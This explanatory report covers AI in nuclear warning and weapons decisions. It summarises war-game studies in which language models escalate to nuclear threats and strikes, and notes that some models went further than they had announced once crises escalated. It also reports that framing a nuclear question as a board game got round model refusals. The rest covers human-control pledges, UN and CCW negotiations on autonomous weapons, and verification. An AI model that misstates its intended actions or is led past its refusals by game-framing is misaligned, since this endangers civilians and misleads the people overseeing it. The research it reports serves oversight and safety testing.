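Greater accuracy would also make leaders more inclined to act on the false alarms that remained. If AI cut the daily chance of a false alarm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, false alarms would be ten times rarer. But if the daily chance of an attack were 1 in 10,000, the chance that an alarm was real would rise from 50% to 91%. The improvement makes an accidental war less likely if governments still wait for other evidence. It could make one more likely if it persuades a government that used to wait for explosions to launch on warning.

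The safest use of AI in nuclear warning may be to look only for reasons why an alarm could be false, such as sunlight, an exercise or a scheduled rocket launch. The worst error would be to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm, but a state whose submarines or mobile launchers survived the attack could still retaliate.

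## What language models do in simulated crises

A language model that summarises intelligence for a leader can also suggest how to respond. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) imagine a staff officer at U.S. European Command who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks it for ways to deter an attack. The officer's superiors would still decide, but a model that tends to favour force could give them few peaceful options to choose from.

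Researchers can't study how language models behave in real nuclear crises, so they describe a fictional crisis to a model, ask for its move and repeat the test many times. They can change one thing, such as a deadline, and see whether the moves change. These tests show what a model would advise in such a game, but not what a commander would do with the advice. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, add that the games provide data about language models, not about how human leaders would fight a nuclear war.

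### Two experiments from 2024

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had copies of one model lead eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. According to Elbaum and Panter, each country chose daily from 27 actions, and a language model summed up the results for the next day. Each action added to a total score, from −2 points for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, and all escalated. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) adds that the escalation was hard to predict and sometimes ended in nuclear use. The worst was GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained further on people's ratings of its answers, and an army would be unlikely to use a model in that state.

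Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national-security experts, working in teams, and language models play the same fictional crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed. The models also made much the same moves whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, so they were poor stand-ins for particular people.

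### Payne's nuclear tournament

In a preprint from February 2026, Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. They were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against itself, which made 21 games and 329 turns. A turn went as follows:

1. Each model assessed the situation and how far it could believe its opponent.
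2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced a move, called the signal, and chose its actual move, which could be different. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had chosen.
4. The side with the more violent move gained territory in proportion to the difference, and both sides lost forces.
5. If a move was at the nuclear level, there was a 5–15% chance that an "accident" made it one to three steps more violent. Only the side that had made the move knew it was an accident.

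A side won outright if its lead in territory reached five points. The models chose from 30 moves, which Payne had numbered from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the opponent's capital and cities. The models saw descriptions of the moves but not the numbers.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached 450 (a nuclear strike on a military target) or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
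| Games in which it reached 850 (a nuclear threat against cities) or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached 1,000 (strategic nuclear war) | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Moves that roughly matched its signal | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Games won against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Games won against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

At least one side made a move numbered 450 or higher in 95% of the games, and 850 or higher in 76%. Payne calls the 95% tactical nuclear use, meaning using nuclear weapons on the battlefield. "They do it routinely", he said of the models in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). But the 95% also counts moves 850 and 950, which are threats. According to Payne, a model made such a threat three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so weapons may have exploded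 in slightly fewer than 95% of the games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same 95% for threats alone, although every game included some kind of nuclear signal.

Models reached strategic nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing level 950 in one game and level 725, a campaign of several battlefield strikes, in the other. GPT-5.2 had described the level 725 move as "strictly limited to military targets". The simulation's design made accidents frequent. If the two sides make 20 nuclear-level moves between them and each move has a 10% chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. In the tournament, 86% of the games had at least one.

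The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight moves that involved a concession, a withdrawal or surrender. The mildest move they chose was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which made up about 7% of moves. Opponents followed only 25% of nuclear moves with a milder move.

A model's signals can become less reliable as a crisis escalates. Claude did roughly what it had announced in 84% of its low-level moves. Once it moved well into the nuclear range, it went further than it had announced in 60–70% of cases, so a user who had tested it only on minor disputes would have trusted it too much.

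### What the deadlines changed

Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline after 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 reached 450 in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with a deadline. In a contest over minerals, it was behind on the 15th and last turn. It reasoned that it would have no later chance to recover, used a nuclear weapon and won.

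The deadlines came with different stories, however. In one scenario, the players read that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would face annihilation. In another, they read that the leaders faced execution and that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, which would require playing the same story with and without a deadline. A known last turn also removes a normal reason for restraint, because the opponent cannot retaliate after the game ends, as it could after a real deadline such as an ultimatum.

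Payne's result is still a warning about testing, because a developer who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline might have concluded that it was safe.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), a broader test by researchers from the American think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, used single questions instead of long games. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In a crisis scenario, the model advised a real nuclear-armed country and had five options: no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the countries and added sentences to turn the 151 scenarios into 9,514 questions. Eight models answered each question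 five times, giving 380,560 answers.

The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their crisis answers, and nearly all of these choices were threats. Chinese models had both the lowest rate (ERNIE) and the highest (GLM). Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

These figures conflict less with Payne's 95% than they seem to, because they are rates per answer and his is a rate per game. His games averaged about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each move had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include at least one, and a 9% chance would raise that to 95%. A low rate per answer can therefore become a high rate per crisis if a commander keeps asking for advice. Real answers would not be independent of one another, so this calculation shows only how the two measures are related.

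Jensen and colleagues also found that models often contradicted themselves. When a model was asked the same crisis question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, a variation that an officer who asked only once would not see. A consistent model is not necessarily cautious, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in the crisis scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

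Averaged over the models, the share of nuclear options was 31% when they advised North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. The difference isn't necessarily a bias, since Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. When added sentences said that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, the share rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but didn't clearly change for the other five models.

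A model's behaviour in the crisis scenarios also did not reliably predict its responses to other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models in those scenarios, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

### Rules that reward escalation

In Payne's game, territory decides the winner, and the more violent move gains territory. A side loses some of its forces in a nuclear war, but civilian deaths do not affect the score. The program also makes a threat against cities much weaker until a player has used a nuclear weapon, so the first nuclear strike makes later threats more valuable. Several of the stories include a warning that backing down will bring disaster. A player who wants to win therefore has good reasons to escalate and almost no reason to concede.

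*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a scenario where a nuclear launch was certain to win, only one side had nuclear weapons, and the opponent could not retaliate. Five of the models launched in most runs of every version, even when their side was already winning comfortably. Touchent presented the task as a board game partly because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Choosing the winning move in a board game is weak evidence of what a model would recommend if real people could die, but the results do show that presenting a request as a game can get round a refusal.

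League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, saw escalation when they changed the players' goal. In their first game, two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute set their own aims, carried out nuclear demonstrations and avoided war. In the second, one side received new battlefield nuclear weapons, and the two states again avoided war. In the third, League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. They ran each version only a few times. Their games also differed from Payne's in letting players write their own moves, so they cannot say which difference mattered.

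Payne anticipated part of this criticism, that his Cold War setting had primed the models to behave as they did. He replied that models given identical stories behaved very differently, whichever side they played. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute over an alliance, neither side went beyond nuclear signals in 40 turns, although the story warned both against looking weak. This shows that the stories did not force the models to use nuclear weapons, but they may still have pushed every model in that direction.

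A game that gives the model a goal can still be realistic, because commanders have objectives and would tell a model what they are. If a plain instruction to win a dispute is enough to lead to nuclear strikes, that is a practical danger whether the cause is the model or the instruction.

### What a menu of options does

Six of Payne's 30 moves count as 450 or higher. A player who picked moves at random would choose one of these six 20% of the time, and would do so at least once in 99.9% of games with 31 moves. The 95% figure alone is therefore not evidence that the models favour nuclear weapons. The lack of concessions is more informative, because a random player would concede in 27% of moves and the models never did in about 650. The scoring could explain this, since a concession only loses ground.

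In the benchmark, two of the five crisis options were nuclear, so random answers would have been nuclear 40% of the time. All eight models were well below this. Jensen and colleagues also repeated a sample of questions with "None of the above" added to the options. Models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers and 14 of 24 arms control answers. On arms control, the alternative they proposed was cooperation with conditions attached. Across all subjects, only one of the alternatives they wrote had a nuclear element. The fixed list of options therefore seems to have distorted the answers on arms control more than those on crises.

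Panda and Reddie think models escalate because of their training data. Writers on nuclear strategy have written much more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments' public statements also make them sound more willing to use nuclear weapons than they may be in private, because deterrence depends on appearing willing. This explanation is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it without access to the training data. It also does not easily explain why League and Dawson's players held back until one of them was given a goal.

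League and Dawson propose an experiment to separate these causes. Researchers would use one model and one scenario and vary only whether the player chooses from a menu and whether the game sets the player's goal. A few hundred runs would be enough, but the cause will remain unknown until someone does them.

### Whether results survive rephrasing

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, with very different results.

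| Test | How often GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear move |
|---|---|
| Payne, games without a deadline | 450 or higher in 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, games with a deadline | 450 or higher in 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent, one move, no possible retaliation | Launch in 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues, single questions | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

The four measures differ, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But describing GPT-5.2 as hawkish or peaceful based on one of these tests would be wrong for the others.

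Smaller changes, such as the language of the prompt, also affect how often a model launches. Touchent gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same task in several languages. When its side was already winning, the model launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. He then kept the English text and added an instruction about which language to reason in, with nothing about strategy. The model launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English, more than double the original rate, and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese.

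Touchent suggests that Japanese writing associates nuclear weapons with their victims. In Japanese, the model often brought up the moral consequences of a launch, which the prompt never mentioned. Each result comes from only 30 runs, and four of the nine models launched nearly every time in every language. An army could not rely on Japanese as a safety measure, but it should expect to learn little from an English test about how a model behaves in other languages.

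### Instructions that reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter tested ways to make a model escalate less. They ran the neutral version of Rivera's game ten times per setting with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Before each decision, they asked the model to write about how to de-escalate. This added fewer than 50 words to the prompt, cut the average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear attacks. When they instead gave the model a short summary of research on escalation, the score fell by only 8%.

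They also lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, and this reduced the escalation score by 48%. Halving the temperature squares the ratio between two words' probabilities, so a word that was four times as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. At a temperature close to zero, the model almost always picks the most likely word.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that careless set-ups caused some of the escalation in earlier games. But the average score still rose during the 14 days, and lower scores don't necessarily mean better advice, because the game did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims.

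All eight countries also received the same instruction, whereas in a real crisis only one side might use a cautious model. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost to every model it played, because its opponents learned that they could pressure it. Those losses depend on how Payne scored the games, but a government that expected similar losses might remove the instruction when it mattered most.

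### Newer models and human players

All the models in these studies are older than today's leading models, and the results show no trend that would predict how newer models behave. Even models of the same generation from one company can differ. Touchent found that when neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. When its side was losing, Opus launched in 90%. An army would have to test the exact model it planned to use, with the instructions, documents and tools it would have, and retest it after every update.

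Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people do the same task, so nobody knows whether experts would have been more restrained. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that isn't a fair comparison because real leaders fear the consequences, unlike players in a game. League and Dawson point out that war games push human players towards action too. If officers playing under Payne's rules used nuclear weapons in 95% of their games, his result would reflect the rules, whereas a figure of 20% would be a reason to distrust the models' advice.

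Even that comparison would leave out the person receiving the advice. Jensen and colleagues call for studies of people working with models. Researchers could give some officers in a simulated crisis a model's recommendations, give others none, and compare their decisions. An officer might dismiss a reckless proposal at once but find it harder to recognise a mild-sounding nuclear threat as a mistake, and the models in the benchmark proposed such threats far more often than strikes.

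## Agreements on keeping people in the decision

A leader can reject a language model's advice only if the leader still makes the decision. Several governments have promised to keep people involved in military decisions, but none of the promises below is a binding treaty, and most do not define their most important terms.

### What the United States and China have said

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary included the same point.

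The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It leaves out the software that detects missiles, assesses the opponent's intentions or drafts options, any of which could mislead a leader who has full control of the launch. The Biden administration went further in its 2022 nuclear policy, promising a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. The Lima statement also doesn't define control, so a government could switch on a fully automatic "Dead Hand" launch system and claim that switching it on was the human decision.

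No inspector checks whether either country keeps this promise, but both have good reason to, because a state that lets a computer launch its nuclear weapons could be destroyed as a result of its own false alarm. Agreements on conventional weapons need verification more, since breaking a promise about drones may help a state win a battle.

President Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports what Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day. He used the administration's term for AI, "super intelligence" or SI, and described the understanding in three ways:

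- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These wordings set very different rules. Suppose a general orders an offensive and releases 1,000 drones that choose their own targets. The last wording allows this because a human launched the operation. The wording about "major military actions" allows it only if "action" means the whole offensive rather than each drone's attack. Requiring people to take part in "any military decisions" would forbid the drones, but it would also forbid the automatic guns that protect ships from missiles, and probably neither leader meant to give those up.

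No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi said the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control". The quotation doesn't mention weapons or military decisions. Xi had also called for AI to be "always under human control" that summer, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*, so he may have been repeating a general position. According to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", but the White House did not answer a request for comment on the agreement. The understanding is best treated as one American official's account of a conversation until either government publishes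 a text.

### Votes at the United Nations

UN General Assembly resolutions show how many governments support an idea, but they are not binding. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution that called for consultations on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. A year later, in resolution 80/57, the Assembly asked states to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". That resolution had received 156 votes in the Assembly's disarmament committee, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. In October 2026, 163 states supported a new resolution in the same committee. The Red Cross, quoted by A News, described it as a call to negotiate an instrument.

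These votes overstate the support for a treaty, because an "instrument" can also be a voluntary code of conduct. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that want binding rules (*Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, 2026).

The Assembly also adopted a resolution in late 2025 on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. The United States and Russia voted against it, although the United States had accepted in Lima a year earlier that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons.

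### The consensus rule

Most of the detailed work takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The convention has separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026), and supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want to add another.

The parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal that the other 127 support. At the review conference of December 2021, most governments wanted to start negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) holds Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing this. The conference instead gave experts ten days in 2022 to consider proposals.

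Supporters of consensus argue that a rule has more effect if the countries that build autonomous weapons accept it. Critics answer that requiring consensus lets these countries delay any rule indefinitely. Human Rights Watch points out that other governments negotiated treaties against landmines and cluster munitions in separate processes. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and several of Russia's neighbours began leaving it in 2025, but most states still belong to it.

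Negotiations within the convention can also begin without consensus. Under Article 8, a majority of the parties, at least 65, can convene a conference to negotiate a protocol. Stop Killer Robots reports that 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. But some of them may not want to convene a conference over the major powers' objections. Opponents could also argue that the conference would have to adopt a protocol by consensus, because Article 8 says that parties adopt new protocols in the same manner as the convention itself.

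### What the experts agreed in September 2026

A group of government experts spent 30 days over three years writing the elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report does not create new law, but AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) calls it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, characterised a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained on the last day that the test in the final version is what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. A Patriot battery would therefore seem to count even if its crew had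 set it to manual. A weapon sent against a particular formation that people have identified falls outside the definition, but one that picks its own targets from a category, such as any tank, falls within it. The American directive on autonomous weapons makes much the same distinction.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the July 2026 draft. The draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires. It restricted other autonomous weapons by requiring people to exercise judgement and control, and by requiring states to test the weapons in realistic and varied conditions and ensure they identified and selected targets predictably and reliably.

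The prohibition does not specify how confident an operator has to be. The loitering weapon described earlier searches farmland for missile launchers and has a 40% chance of diving at a civilian lorry. One government could say that nobody can limit the effects of such a weapon, while another could say that its operator had anticipated the risk and accepted it. The meaning of control is equally flexible. Türkiye stated for the record that the report does not require constant, direct human control, and Italy's delegate said that people could exercise control directly or indirectly. Setting the area and duration of an attack might therefore count as sufficient control.

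The experts weakened parts of the draft to reach agreement. In den Bosch explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that he removed one paragraph because some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, and "should" might have weakened duties states already have. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. France listed subjects that the report does not settle, including legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission settings, and the technical details of tests.

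### What each side wants

The Red Cross wants two further rules. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because the Red Cross finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not risk hitting civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. The second would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus can be a lawful target while it carries soldiers but not after they get off, and a weapon may not detect the change. The second rule would have forbidden the apparently autonomous attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, however well the drone's software worked.

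Russia told the other parties in September that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of control. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that the United States also considers existing law sufficient. The United States praised the experts' report and proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law to these weapons. China welcomed the report and asked for a next step that everyone could accept. Human Rights Watch listed China in 2021 as supporting new law only on the use of autonomous weapons, which would leave China free to develop and build them.

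Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed at the November conference to begin negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of such negotiations, according to an article quoted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

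### The decision of 21 November 2026

At the Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons instead. Experts now have two years to develop it and recommend whether it should be binding.

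The experts now have to produce an instrument, while the 2021 agreement only required them to consider proposals. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that a binding agreement was still possible. But the parties will again decide by consensus in 2028, so the United States or Russia could accept the instrument's contents and still insist that they remain voluntary. Unless both change their positions, a voluntary text seems more likely than a binding protocol.

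### Why human approval is hard to verify

Arms control usually limits things that an opponent can count. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, and filling it with concrete takes time. Whether a weapon needs human approval, however, is often only a setting. A Patriot crew can change from manual to auto-fire mode in moments, and the battery looks the same from outside.

Even if an inspector confirms that a drone unit's software asks for approval before each attack, the unit could load another version that night. Inspectors can partly solve this with a hash, a short number that is calculated from a file and changes if the file does. If the drone's hash matches that of an approved version, the drone is almost certainly carrying that version. But the check covers only the moment it is made, and someone must first have examined the approved version. Türkiye has already said that it does not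 read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data.

Wreckage sometimes provides better evidence, as the missing antennas and unencrypted code of the drones in Zaporizhzhia did. But finding an antenna would not have proved that a person was in control.

Negotiators could avoid the problem by restricting every weapon that can choose targets, whatever its settings, which would fit the experts' definition. But minicomputers like those in the Russian drones are cheap, and an army could put one in almost any drone with a camera. The rule might cover a large part of the drones in Ukraine, so neither army would be likely to accept it.

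### What the proposed safeguards could detect

| Safeguard | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Missing or hurried approvals | Whether the officer understood the target |
| Testing standards | Unreliable target recognition | The mode a crew uses in battle |
| Notifications | Activity that differs from what a state announced | The settings of the weapons |
| Incident hotline | The other government's explanation | Whether the explanation is true |
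| Limits on area and duration | A weapon outside its area or active for too long | Whether a person approved the attack |

A log could show that an officer approved 100 targets in half an hour. Armies will not show their logs to an opponent during a war, but they could send a hash of each day's log to a neutral body without revealing what the log contains. If investigators later received the log, they could use the hash to check that nobody had changed it after the hash was made. This check would not expose an attack that nobody logged, or an entry that was false from the beginning, such as an approval that a program clicked automatically.

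A weapon's software can change faster than testers can check it. To be 95% confident that a weapon picks a wrong target in fewer than one in 1,000 trials, testers need about 3,000 trials without an error. At 100 trials a day, this takes a month. If the army retrains the software every week, it will replace the version being tested before the tests are finished. States therefore need to decide which changes require a new test. The United States said in September that the experts had not had enough time to agree on when and how to review modifications.

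Notifications and hotlines are better at preventing misunderstandings than at exposing cheating. A navy could announce that its ships' guns will fire automatically at anything that comes within a certain distance, so that an opponent keeps its drones away. But the notice has to reach the people who need it, and Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch apparently did not. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents. A government could use it to explain that a drone had attacked by mistake, although it would say the same if it had ordered the attack. A log with a hash from before the incident would make the explanation more believable. A phone call also takes minutes, so it would help in a crisis that develops over hours but not in a seconds-long exchange between automated systems.

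Limits on area and duration are the easiest to check because they partly depend on hardware. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and has fuel for 30 minutes cannot hit anything more than 50 kilometres from its launch point, whatever software it runs. The other side can track it by radar if it crosses an agreed line and measure its fuel tank if it crashes. Such limits would suit a border or a disputed stretch of sea in peacetime. Armies at war are unlikely to accept them for weapons that search for radars or launchers far behind the front, because those weapons must fly far and search for a long time to be useful.
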